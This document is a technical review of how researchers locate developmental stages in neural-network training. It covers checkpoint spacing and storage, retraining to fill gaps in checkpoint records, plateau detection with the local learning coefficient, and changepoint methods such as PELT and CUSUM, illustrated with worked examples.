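In both fields, a thinning test compares a dense record with sparser versions of itself, so it can't reveal changes that the dense record missed. A result that stays the same under heavy thinning probably doesn't depend on the spacing, but one that is still changing at the densest spacing might change again with a denser record.

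### Four published boundaries on two doubling grids

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer language model for 50,000 steps. They placed stage boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, where a smoothed curve of one measure levelled off. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth one for most of their analysis, so about 20 of the analysed checkpoints fell in the short third stage, between steps 6,500 and 8,500.

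The table shows which checkpoints would fall in each stage after the first if the study had used only a doubling grid. It covers two such grids with different offsets.

| Stage (steps) | Checkpoints on the grid 512, 1,024, 2,048 ... | Checkpoints on the grid 768, 1,536, 3,072 ... |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 6,500 | 1,024; 2,048; 4,096 | 1,536; 3,072; 6,144 |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | 8,192 | none |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | 16,384 | 12,288 |
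| 17,000 to 50,000 | 32,768 | 24,576; 49,152 |

On the second grid, the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 both fall between the checkpoints at steps 6,144 and 12,288, so they merge into one and the third stage disappears. The merger would also affect claims about mechanism. In this model, attention to the previous token rises through the third and fourth stages in the heads that will supply the induction heads, and the induction heads form in the fourth. Both changes could fall between those two checkpoints, which would leave their order unknown.

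Suppose each checkpoint comes at twice the step number of the one before, and the grid's offset is random on a logarithmic scale. A stage from step a to step b then contains a checkpoint with probability log₂(b/a), if b is less than twice a. For the third stage this is log₂(8,500/6,500), or about 0.39, so roughly six offsets in ten miss it. Guaranteeing a checkpoint inside it would require a ratio of no more than about 1.3 between neighbouring checkpoints. Even then, one checkpoint is rarely enough to locate two boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues list the interval between checkpoints among the choices that affect where their method puts a boundary.

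### Thinning tests on training runs

Several studies have thinned the records of real training runs or compared records of different density. Sparser records generally still show the order of widely separated events and the presence of long-lasting signals, but they are less reliable for counts, exact dates and brief signals.

*Mode Dynamics* (2026) describes a small network's training as movement along a few directions, or modes, ranked by how much they affect its behaviour. The researchers trained five networks for 100,000 steps each, recorded the weights every 100 steps, and then kept every record, every second, every fifth or every tenth. The effective number of modes rose from 2.0 with 1,000 steps between records to 3.0 with 100. The broader conclusion that a handful of modes describes the training well held at every spacing. However, the effective number was still rising at the 100-step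 spacing, and the researchers did not analyse every step. Their thinned schedules were nested, so the test varied the spacing but apparently not the offset.

*Loss Knows Best* (2026) looks for wrong labels in video datasets by following the loss on each example across checkpoints. A label that names the wrong action tends to show up in the loss over a long part of training, so the method still worked well with moderately fewer checkpoints. Errors in the order of events can show up at only some checkpoints, and thinning hurt their detection much more. The full set of checkpoints gave the best results on every task.

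*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) compares checkpoint densities across networks of six sizes, with records of between 76 and 206 checkpoints. During training, a measure of how many dimensions the internal representations use falls to a minimum. Coarser sampling could move this minimum by a few hundred steps, but it still came before the network learned any of the three hard tasks, at every size and density tested. This is good evidence for the order, although it rests on only three tasks per network.

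Researchers could use the public Pythia models to test the effect of offset without any new training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used every 10,000th step from step 3,000 on, and the public grid contains nine other series with the same spacing. If a reported turning point moves when researchers repeat the analysis on those series, its date depends on the offset.

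### Placing a limited number of checkpoints

A mixed grid reduces the risk of a long period without checkpoints. The simplest way to build one is to combine two grids. Hoogland and colleagues did this for a second small network, trained for 500,000 steps on a regression task, by saving 100 linearly spaced checkpoints and 90 log-spaced ones. The linear checkpoints keep every gap to about 5,000 steps or less, and the log-spaced ones make the early gaps much smaller.

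Another design lets the gap grow steadily during training. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) used a gap of 100 steps at the start and 25,000 at the end of a million-step run. The gap at step t is then 100 + 0.0249t, which puts the nth checkpoint at about step

4,016 × (e^(0.0249n) − 1).

The first few checkpoints fall at steps 101, 205 and so on, almost evenly spaced. Well after step 4,000, the spacing is approximately logarithmic, with each checkpoint about 2.5% later than the one before. The whole run needs 222 checkpoints, about 50 of them in the first 10,000 steps. Pythia's public grid has 21 in the same range.

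Researchers can also save checkpoints in bursts, a design that Timmons and Preacher describe for studies of people. A study of network training might save ten checkpoints, 20 steps apart, every 10,000 steps. Each burst would show how much a score fluctuates over short periods, which helps an analyst judge whether two distant checkpoints differ by more than ordinary fluctuation. The bursts would not help to find a transition that falls between them.

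Adolph and Robinson advise sampling coarsely first and then adding observations between stable periods. With networks, an analyst can find when an ability appears by repeatedly testing the checkpoint halfway across the interval that contains the change. Ten halvings narrow a 1,000-step interval to one step, if the checkpoints exist. However, this search finds only one switch even if the ability came and went several times. It also skips any interval in which the ability is present at both ends or absent at both, so it misses changes in between. Similarly, coarse measurements of children's growth give no hint that it happens in spurts.

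*Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* (Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick, 2024) shows that if change is linear, two well-measured time points are enough to estimate its rate, and extra ones between them add little. One study of ageing, with six rounds of measurement over 13 years, could have dropped a round without losing statistical power if it had lasted 12 days longer. But the calculation assumes the shape of the change, which a study of stages is trying to establish.

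### What dense checkpoints cost

A checkpoint that holds only weights takes four bytes per weight at the common 32-bit precision. A checkpoint used to resume training must also hold the state of the optimiser, the program that turns each step's results into weight changes. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, which makes the file about three times as large as one with weights alone. The table shows this calculation for several grids.

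| Network and grid | Checkpoints | Weights only | With optimiser state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million weights, every 10 steps for 50,000 steps | 5,000 | 67 GB | 201 GB |
| 1 billion weights, Pythia's public grid | 154 | 0.6 TB | 1.8 TB |
| 1 billion weights, every 100 steps for 143,000 steps | 1,430 | 5.7 TB | 17 TB |
| 12 billion weights, every 100 steps for 143,000 steps | 1,430 | 69 TB | 206 TB |
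| 12 billion weights, every step for 143,000 steps | 143,000 | 6,900 TB | 20,600 TB |

The first row covers the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, whose complete record would fit on an ordinary disk. Most research groups could not save a checkpoint at every step for a model with billions of weights.

Compression saves the least space early in training, when dense checkpoints matter most. *ULPack* (2026) losslessly compresses the differences between successive checkpoints. For Pythia's 70-million-weight model, the compressed differences took up 83.5% of the original size early in training and 51.6% at the end. Closer checkpoints differ less and so compress better. For BLOOM, another model, reducing the gap from 10,000 to 5,000 steps lowered the average compressed size from 57.1% to 52.7% of the original. Storing twice as many checkpoints would therefore take about 85% more space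 instead of 100% more.

Saving also takes time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analysed a language model's training on 504 graphics processors (GPUs) and counted 523 saves in 55 days, about one every 2.2 hours in the main phase. Each save briefly paused the computation, and the accumulating files were the main reason storage use grew. Such a schedule serves mainly to limit the work lost in a hardware failure, so its spacing may not suit a study of how a model develops.

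Logging measurements takes far less storage than saving weights. A training program could compute 100 measures at every step of a 143,000-step run and store them in about 57 MB, roughly a seventieth of the size of one weights-only checkpoint for a one-billion-weight model. The measures could include the loss on a fixed set of sentences or each head's induction score on a short repeated sequence. Computing them slows the training, and researchers must choose them before it starts. A measure invented later can be computed only from the saved checkpoints.

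### Training again to fill a gap

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes a scan that trained a small network twice. The first pass recorded the loss, the accuracy, the overall size of the weights and a hash every 100 steps, but saved no weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The researcher then selected the steps of interest by a fixed rule, trained the network again from the same seed, and saved the weights only at those steps. If a hash did not match the one from the first pass, the program stopped. A match means that the new checkpoint has exactly the weights that the first run had at that step. The two passes can take up to twice the time of a single run.

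Researchers can fill a gap in the record by resuming training from a stored checkpoint that precedes it. Several early events fall in Pythia's gap between steps 512 and 1,000, which covers 488 steps, or 0.34% of the run. Saving every tenth step in that gap for a one-billion-weight model would take about 200 GB. Late gaps on a doubling grid require much more retraining. Retraining from step 65,536 to step 131,072 would repeat 46% of a run of Pythia's length.

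To continue the original run exactly, the resumed program must restore the weights, both of the optimiser's running averages, the point reached in the learning-rate schedule, and the state of any random-number generator still in use. It must also give the network the same batches in the same order. The running averages carry information from earlier steps. With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used, one average reaches back about 10 steps and the other about 1,000, so a program that resumed without them would still be rebuilding the longer one after 488 steps. Starting again from step 0 avoids this problem because the optimiser has no history at that point.

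Even with everything restored, a GPU may not repeat its earlier results. It splits long sums among many small processors, and the order in which the parts are added can vary. Because the computer rounds after each addition, a different order can change the last digits. Software settings can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* checked those settings by running the same stretch of training twice from each of three checkpoints and requiring every bit of the weights, optimiser state and raw outputs to agree. Comparing only accuracy could have missed a difference, because two runs that have drifted apart can round to the same accuracy.

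The effect of a tiny difference depends on when it occurs. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made very small changes to the weights or to either of the optimiser's running averages at different checkpoints, then continued training. The changed and unchanged runs soon took almost unrelated steps from one sensitive checkpoint, but their steps agreed to within 4% from a stable one. Changing the order of the data altered the loss on unseen text by about 0.5 nats, compared with less than 0.06 for the small changes to weights or optimiser state. A refilled record with the right data order may therefore reproduce the loss curve closely even if the weights diverge, but this doesn't establish that a particular attention head would form at the same point in training.

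Researchers have already refilled the early part of some public records. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) studied MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained from several seeds for two million steps. The first public checkpoint after the initial weights was at step 20,000, when the models already held nearly as much information for many tasks as they would at the end of training. The researchers retrained five seeds from the original initial weights and saved 29 checkpoints for each, up to step 20,000. They found that performance rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a period with no public checkpoints.

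They could not repeat the original runs exactly because the training text was not public, so they assembled a similar collection. To check the match, they continued the new runs to step 40,000 and compared the two sets of models at the steps they shared. Performance followed the same path in both. They also measured the angle between the parts of the models' internal representations that carry information about a task, which is 0° for identical parts and 90° for unrelated ones. The angle was about 60° between the refilled and original models, and more than 80° between models from different seeds. The new runs were therefore closer to the originals than runs from another seed would have been, but they did not reproduce them.

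When an analyst joins such a record to the original, a measure that compares neighbouring checkpoints may therefore jump at the join, and a boundary-finding algorithm could report the jump as a transition. Checkpoints saved at the same steps in both records help to expose this problem. According to allenai's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the model card for another refilled record, the Allen Institute for AI trained its one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model again from the original initial weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. The card states that the new checkpoints are not identical to the original run because the training is non-deterministic. Both records have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so an analyst can measure how much the two records differ before combining them.

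For some models, only retraining can recover checkpoints from early training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sampled early training more densely than late training wherever the public checkpoints allowed it. The public checkpoints for OLMo-3-7B begin at about 4 billion tokens. Those for Apertus-8B are about 210 billion tokens apart, so the first one comes when a Pythia model would have finished 70% of its training.

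## Finding boundaries as plateaus in a smoothed curve

Even with dense checkpoints, researchers need a rule for where one stage ends and the next begins. One rule puts a boundary wherever a chosen measure temporarily stops rising or falling. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to the local learning coefficient (LLC) in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. That paper is the final version of the study that placed boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 of a small language model's training.

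### The local learning coefficient

The loss landscape assigns a loss to every possible setting of a network's weights. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss. The landscape there is degenerate if many small changes leave the loss the same or almost the same. The LLC measures this, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy.

To define it, take all the weight settings near the minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum's, and let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. The LLC, written λ, is the number of times this volume halves when ε halves, in the limit of very small ε:

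λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)].

If the loss rises as w² in some direction, it stays within ε of its minimum for w between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε narrows that range by a factor of √2, so the direction contributes ½ to the LLC. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ contributes ¼, and one that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃² therefore has an LLC of 3/2, and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. Multiplying any of these terms by a positive constant changes how steeply the loss rises but not the LLC. The LLC is roughly a count of the directions that affect the loss, so researchers also use it to measure the network's complexity.

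Nobody can compute these volumes for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start at a checkpoint w* and take a random walk through nearby weight settings. Each step combines the gradient of the loss, some random noise and a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*),

where n is the number of training samples and β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. In a degenerate region the walk can wander without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint. This took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about six for training the model.

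The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were still stable if the pull back towards w* was strong enough, but why this works is an open question. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, write that they cannot guarantee that the estimated values are correct for language models, but have reason to think their order is. Correct ordering would be enough to locate peaks and troughs in the curve, but not to measure how flat the curve is where its rise or fall slows without reversing.

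### From estimates to boundaries

The reason for treating plateaus as boundaries comes from Bayesian statistics, where the result of learning is a probability distribution over all weight settings. With n samples, most of the probability lies in the region with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ × log n.

As n grows, the first term gains weight relative to the second, and the distribution can jump from a simple region to a more complex one with lower loss. For example, if the second region's loss is lower by 0.01 and its LLC is higher by 10, the jump comes at about 9,100 samples. Between jumps the LLC stays level. This is only an analogy, because networks learn by gradient descent rather than by updating this distribution. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes to be more gradual in larger models, with brief pauses between them. The jumps in this example raise the LLC, but the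 LLC falls in three of their ten stages, which they do not fully explain.

To find the pauses, they smooth the estimates with a Gaussian process, which in effect replaces each estimate with a weighted average of those around it, giving the nearest the most weight. The analyst chooses how far the averaging reaches. They then calculate the slope of the smoothed curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. They place a boundary wherever the slope is zero.

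A curve that flattens briefly and then continues to rise may never reach a slope of exactly zero. The method therefore also counts a point as a boundary if the size of the slope is at a local minimum and below a set tolerance. Without the local-minimum condition, several neighbouring checkpoints could all count as boundaries.

### Ten stages in two small models

The table lists the five stages Hoogland and colleagues found in the two-layer language model, with average rates calculated from the change in the LLC.

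| Steps | Change in LLC | Per 1,000 steps | Per doubling of the step | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | +26.4 | +29 | undefined from step 0 | which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | +22.5 | +4.0 | +7.9 | common longer sequences, use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −1.57 | −0.8 | −4.1 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | +8.62 | +1.0 | +8.6 | induction heads |
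| 17,000 to 50,000 | +1.77 | +0.05 | +1.1 | no significant change found |

The second model has about 52,000 weights. It is given several pairs of numbers that follow a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and must predict the next answer. The stage boundaries, placed using 190 checkpoints on a mixed grid, are at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. Over the five resulting stages, the LLC rose by 21 and then 149, fell by 12 and then 44, and finally rose by 4. The model first learned the best prediction that ignores the example pairs, and then learned to use them. During the two stages in which the LLC fell, it became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

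The directions of these changes show which boundaries depend on the tolerance. In the language model, the LLC goes from rising to falling at step 6,500 and back to rising at step 8,500, so its slope must cross zero at both. The slope also changes sign at steps 40,000 and 320,000 in the regression model. But the LLC rises on both sides of the language model's boundary at step 900 and the regression model's at step 1,000, and it falls on both sides of the regression model's boundary at step 126,000. The slope need not reach zero at these three boundaries, so an analyst with a stricter tolerance might have missed them. The language model's boundary at step 17,000 could belong to either group, because the last stage contains further possible plateaus that Hoogland and colleagues disregard as too noisy to interpret.

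Most of the stages coincide with changes in behaviour or structure, but the match is loose. The attention heads that later form the induction circuit begin to connect during the second stage, before their attention patterns change. In the regression model, performance on later examples stops improving around step 23,000, in the middle of a stage. A one-layer language model had an extra boundary at about step 400, and the researchers did not investigate why its LLC fell from then until step 900.

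The order of the stages also has a simpler explanation than degeneracy. A network needs information about position to learn many longer sequences, and it needs previous-token heads before induction heads can work. Such dependencies would produce a sequence of S-shaped improvements however the LLC changed. Barez and colleagues add that the evidence for the LLC is mostly retrospective. Researchers have matched its changes to known events after training, and nobody has yet shown that it can predict a transition.

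### Other seeds, settings and measures

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), the first version of the study, covered one language-model seed and five regression seeds. The final version covers five of each. The first four language-model stages recur in all five seeds, while the last stage splits further in three of them. All five regression stages recur in every seed. This recurrence is good evidence that the stages are not just noise in a single curve. It matters most for the regression model's last stage, because its rise of 3.56 is smaller than the typical standard deviation between repeated estimates, 4.2.

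Wang and colleagues trained three more language models with the same design, and some of the runs had no third stage, the one in which the LLC falls. In every run, however, the LLC of certain individual heads began to fall after the second stage. They calculated this refined LLC by letting the random walk change only one head's weights. The decline therefore seems real, but in some runs it is too small to make the whole network's LLC fall.

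They also recalculated the LLC of the original network on other kinds of text. On some, such as scientific abstracts, the fall ran from about step 5,500 to step 8,000, instead of from 6,500 to 8,500. On others, including children's stories, it flattened out. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to raising a sampling setting, nβ, from 23 to 30, and only secondarily to the text. If they are right, a modest change to the estimator moved a boundary by about 1,000 steps, half the length of the stage that starts there, on the same network and checkpoints.

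The refined LLC also showed that the original stage of induction-head formation combines at least two developments. When measured on computer code, the curves for the two induction heads peaked several thousand steps apart. Disabling each head in turn confirmed that they begin to contribute to in-context learning at different times.

Both studies compared the LLC with measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These curvature measures depend mostly on the steepest directions, so they can miss changes in the flat ones. In the regression model, they showed only one of the four boundaries. In the language model, the Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions, showed changes near steps 900 and 8,500 but did not separate the second and third stages. Wang and colleagues point out that the two methods use different information about the landscape,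 so they are unlikely to share errors. Their agreement at steps 900 and 8,500 therefore supports those boundaries. The boundary at step 6,500 has less support, since the Hessian trace did not show it and a sampling setting may have moved it.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tested the link between stages and the LLC in many more runs, using 25 networks that learned by trial and error. The researchers estimated the LLC at six log-spaced checkpoints in each of three phases. The estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. But the researchers placed the checkpoints within phases they had already identified, so the results don't show whether plateaus in the LLC would have given the same boundaries. They also chose the training settings that gave the largest share of runs with two transitions.

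### What automatic detection settles

Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the boundaries: the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time axis (steps or their logarithm) and the tolerance. They add that once researchers fix these, a program can identify the stages "without further human judgment".

This prevents an analyst from moving one boundary towards an interesting event while leaving the others alone. Anyone with the same estimates and settings will get the same boundaries, and applying the settings unchanged to a new seed tests whether the boundaries hold there. But an analyst can still choose the settings because the resulting stages look sensible. Although the code is public, the description of the procedure does not give the smoothing or tolerance values or show how changing them affects the boundaries. The list also omits the settings of the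 random walk, which Wang and colleagues suspect moved a boundary.

Smoothing affects the number of stages as well as when they begin and end. With averaging over more steps, the peak at step 6,500 and the trough at step 8,500 would move towards each other and eventually cancel out, leaving a curve that rises throughout but more slowly in that region. The procedure would then find one boundary there or none, depending on the tolerance. Too little smoothing creates extra boundaries, because every random wiggle adds a peak and a trough.

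### Logarithmic and linear time

The slope of the LLC with respect to log t, where t is the training step and the logarithm is natural, equals t times its slope with respect to t:

dλ/d(log t) = t × dλ/dt.

Since t is positive, one slope is zero exactly when the other is, so the peaks and troughs of a given smoothed curve are at the same steps on either axis.

A near-plateau can move when the step axis changes from linear to logarithmic. Suppose the LLC is always rising, and its slope per step is lowest at step 10,000 and increases with the square of the distance from there, reaching twice its minimum 5,000 steps away. The near-plateau is at step 10,000 on a linear axis but at step 8,333 on a logarithmic one, where the slope is multiplied by the step number and later slopes therefore get more weight. If the slope took 6,000 steps to double instead, it would have no local minimum on the logarithmic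 axis, and the boundary would disappear.

The effect of the tolerance also depends on whether the slope is measured against steps or the logarithm of steps. A tolerance of 1 on the logarithmic slope allows a rise of 1.1 per 1,000 steps at step 900 but only 0.06 per 1,000 at step 17,000. A fixed tolerance of 1.1 per 1,000 steps would be far too loose late in training. The LLC rose by an average of only 1.0 per 1,000 steps during the stage in which the induction heads formed, so much of that stage could count as flat.

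Smoothing can move even the peaks and troughs, because it changes the curve. A fixed averaging window of 1,000 steps blurs the whole first stage, which lasts only 900 steps. A window set to 10% of the current step number covers 90 steps at step 900 and 1,700 at step 17,000. The axis used for smoothing is therefore a separate choice from the axis used for the slope, and a paper needs to report both.

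The axis also affects which changes look abrupt, as it does for the spread of attention sinks in Pythia and OLMo. The language model's LLC rose much faster in the second stage than in the fourth when measured per 1,000 steps, but slightly more slowly when measured per doubling of the step count.

### Two claims about abruptness

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that a transition can be visible without plotting training time on a logarithmic scale. They trained a network with 3.6 million weights to produce Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds and 600 epochs. They report that several statistics of the generated text changed together at epochs 230 to 250, as the network began producing whole words instead of fragments.

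They contrast this with earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who plotted the abilities of different models against model size on a logarithmic scale. Those plots compare separately trained models, so a result about time within one training run neither supports nor contradicts their findings. A logarithmic time axis would not have hidden the transition either. The number of different misspelled words peaked near epoch 250, and the peak appears at the same epoch on either axis. The reported band takes up 3.3% of a linear axis and 1.3% of a logarithmic one starting at epoch 1, so it would look even more abrupt on the logarithmic axis. It is easy to see on a linear plot largely because it comes 40% of the way through a short run. In a run of 60,000 epochs, it would take up 0.03% of the linear axis.

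Hong and Hong's dates for the transition are less secure than their evidence that it is visible. They describe the network at step 300 as still approaching the transition and place step 350 within it, although their main band ends at 250. The growth in correct words that they link to the transition runs from 250 to 400. They also use "epoch" and "step" interchangeably, although an epoch normally means a full pass through the training text and contains many steps. A fixed rule like the plateau procedure would at least have required them to choose one set of dates.

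The second claim, from informal discussion among researchers, is that all known transitions take up an appreciable share of logarithmic training time, perhaps more than 5%. Whether a transition passes that threshold can depend on whether training time is counted from the first step or the first token. In small models, induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is one doubling. In a run of 10,000 steps, that is 7.5% of the 13.3 doublings counted from the first step, but 3% of the roughly 33 doublings counted from the first token. The ratio of the transition's end to its beginning is two in either case.

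Checkpoint spacing could also make the claim look truer than it is. On a doubling grid covering a run as long as Pythia's, each gap takes up 5.8% of logarithmic time, so an analyst who measures a transition from the last checkpoint before it to the first one after it will never find one shorter than that. Denser records allow shorter estimates. The third stage of Hoogland and colleagues' language model takes up only 2.5% of logarithmic time counted from step 1, and Hong and Hong's band takes up about half as much, if their narrower dates are right.

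## Finding boundaries with changepoint algorithms and hidden Markov models

Plateau detection relies on the slope of a single smoothed curve, but researchers also use two general statistical tools that need no smoothing. A changepoint algorithm compares ways of cutting a series into segments and keeps the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity. A hidden Markov model (HMM) assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states, and the analyst places a boundary wherever the state changes. In their usual forms, both tools use the order of the checkpoints but not the number of training steps between them.

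### Cost and penalty

The simplest changepoint model assumes that a measure stays near one level within a stage and moves to a new level at each boundary. The cost C of a segment is the sum of the squared differences between its values and their mean. The standard method, which Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014) describe in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, chooses the number of boundaries, m, and their positions to minimise

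C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + C(segment m + 1) + βm.

The method adds a penalty β for each boundary. An extra boundary never makes the fit worse, so without a penalty the method could put every checkpoint in its own stage.

Suppose eight checkpoints have the scores 1, 2, 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The table shows the best division for each number of boundaries, and its total cost at two penalties.

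| Boundaries | Best division | Squared error | Total if β = 5 | Total if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 2 1 2 6 7 9 10 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 1 2 1 2 / 6 7 9 10 | 11 | 16 | **31** |
| 2 | 1 2 1 2 / 6 7 / 9 10 | 2 | **12** | 42 |
| 3 | 1 2 1 2 / 6 / 7 / 9 10 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 61.5 |

Any penalty below 1/3 gives eight stages, a penalty of 5 gives three, and any penalty between 9 and 84.5 gives two.

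Even with standard formulas for the penalty, the analyst has choices to make. In this model each boundary adds two unknowns, its position and a new mean. If the noise has a variance of 1, Akaike's criterion sets β at 4 for a series of any length, while Schwarz's sets it at 2 ln n for n checkpoints, or about 10 for Pythia's 154. For any other variance, the analyst must multiply these values by the noise variance, which usually has to be estimated. In the example, Schwarz's penalty is 4.2 if the variance is 1 and 16.6 if it is 4, so whether the last four checkpoints form one stage or two depends on the estimate.

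Haynes and colleagues developed a way to find the best division for every penalty in a range. In one of their examples, the number of changepoints took six different values as the penalty rose from 5.5 to 11. It was eight for penalties between 8.2 and 9.2, and seven at a penalty of 10. A paper that reports results for only one penalty doesn't show how the number of changepoints varies with the penalty.

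The model can also find stages in a curve that has none. Suppose the scores at 100 checkpoints rise in a straight line from 0 to 10, and the analyst uses Schwarz's penalty, which is 9.2 for a noise variance of 1. The division with the lowest penalized error has six stages, because a model made of constant levels can only approximate a slope with a series of steps. *cpop* (Fearnhead and Grose, 2022) describes software that fits connected straight lines instead and applies the penalty to each change of slope. It would treat the same line as a single stage.

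### Two ways to search

A series of 154 checkpoints has 2¹⁵³ possible divisions, far too many to try one by one. An exact search can avoid this by working through the series from left to right. Let F(t) be the lowest total cost for the first t checkpoints. If the last boundary before t comes after checkpoint s, everything up to s must already be divided in the cheapest way, so

F(t) = the smallest value, over all s < t, of F(s) + C(checkpoints s + 1 to t) + β.

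*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced PELT (pruned exact linear time), which speeds this up by discarding values of s that can never again give the minimum. The answer is still exact. The time saved matters little for 154 checkpoints, which have fewer than 12,000 possible segments.

Binary segmentation is an approximate search. It finds the best single boundary in the whole series, splits the series there, and repeats this on each part until no further split improves the fit by more than the penalty for adding a boundary. As *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014) points out, the first step fits the wrong model if the series has several changes, because that model allows only one.

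Binary segmentation is especially prone to missing changes that reverse. Take the scores 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0 and a penalty of 15 per boundary. Boundaries on both sides of the 6s lower the squared error from 54 to 0 and add 30 in penalties, so PELT finds both. The best single boundary lowers the error by only 10.8, less than the penalty, so binary segmentation adds no boundary and reports one stage.

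### Two detectors on one grammar study

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, March 2026) shows how far two methods can disagree on the same checkpoints. Manna, Snyder and Tabor trained one OPT model, a language model design from Meta, on 100 million words for 30,800 steps. They saved checkpoints at irregular intervals, more often early in training. At each checkpoint they tested the model on 67 categories of English grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences per category, one grammatical and one not. For each category they tracked the gap between the model's perplexity on the grammatical sentences and on the ungrammatical ones. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it should be lower on the grammatical sentences if the model has learned the rule.

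They sorted the categories by the sign of the average gap over the first 30% and the last 30% of checkpoints. This step depends on checkpoint spacing, because with dense early saving the first 30% of checkpoints cover much less than 30% of training. They then used two detectors to date the separation in each category: a version of the CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic and a detector from ruptures, a Python library of changepoint algorithms.

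| Group | Categories | Average date, CUSUM | Average date, ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |

By CUSUM, the nine late-separating categories come some 13,000 steps after the others. By ruptures, they hardly differ from the rest.

The two algorithms' dates differ even more for individual categories. For ellipsis, the omission of a repeated noun and one of the nine categories, CUSUM gives step 30,000 and ruptures gives 8,200. The causative category, which tests whether a verb can take an object that is made to do something, has the same two dates. Manna and colleagues count it among the categories that were correct early, although they note elsewhere that its separation is "not very early". For gender agreement in words such as "himself", CUSUM gives the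 earlier date, 2,300, and ruptures gives 9,750.

The averages hide a split in the CUSUM dates. Of the 67 dates, 42 are at or before step 3,050, 19 are at or after step 20,000, and six are in between. All 67 ruptures dates lie between steps 3,450 and 9,750. Manna and colleagues, who use CUSUM as their main method, argue that grammatical structure forms in a critical phase that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000, but only two of the CUSUM dates fall in that range. The ruptures averages fall in that range, but they don't show that the late group is late. The evidence for the critical phase therefore comes from a different detector than the evidence for the late group.

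### Why the CUSUM dates crowd towards the ends

A likely cause is the formula. For each possible boundary t in a series of n checkpoints, Manna and colleagues calculated the mean of the gap after t minus the mean before it, and chose the t with the largest absolute difference. The standard CUSUM statistic, as *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (2019) defines it, weights this difference by the lengths of the two segments:

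√(t(n − t)/n) × |mean after t − mean before t|.

The weight makes the statistic equally noisy at every t. Without it, the statistic is noisiest near the ends, where one of the means comes from only a few checkpoints. In a series of 50 checkpoints with independent noise, the standard deviation of the unweighted difference is about 2.6 times as large at t = 2 as at t = 25. Noise alone therefore tends to put the largest difference near an end.

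The square of the weighted statistic equals the amount by which a boundary at t lowers the squared error. In the eight-checkpoint example, the means before and after the middle boundary are 1.5 and 8, so the squared statistic is 2 × 6.5² = 84.5, which is the drop in squared error from 95.5 to 11. The weighted CUSUM therefore gives the same boundary as the best single split in the cost method, but the unweighted one may not. If the last score is 11 instead of 10, the largest unweighted difference moves from the middle of the series to the last gap, while the weighted statistic still peaks in the middle.

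The unweighted difference can be largest at one end of the curve even without noise. On a straight ramp, it has the same value at every t. If the curve steepens as it rises, the difference is largest at the late end, and if the curve levels off, it is largest at the early end. A boundary dated to step 30,000 could therefore come from a gap that was growing faster and faster, and one dated to step 350 from a gap that grew fast and then slowed.

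Unweighted differences can detect a change near the start or end of a series better than the usual CUSUM, as Horváth, Miller and Rice (2019) show in *A new class of change point test statistics of Rényi type*. But their method excludes a stretch at each end that grows with the length of the series, and they warn that the difference needs either this trimming or a weight. Manna and colleagues also excluded some checkpoints at the edges, but only "a small fraction". The crowding of their dates suggests that they excluded too few, though only recalculating with the weights would confirm or rule this out.

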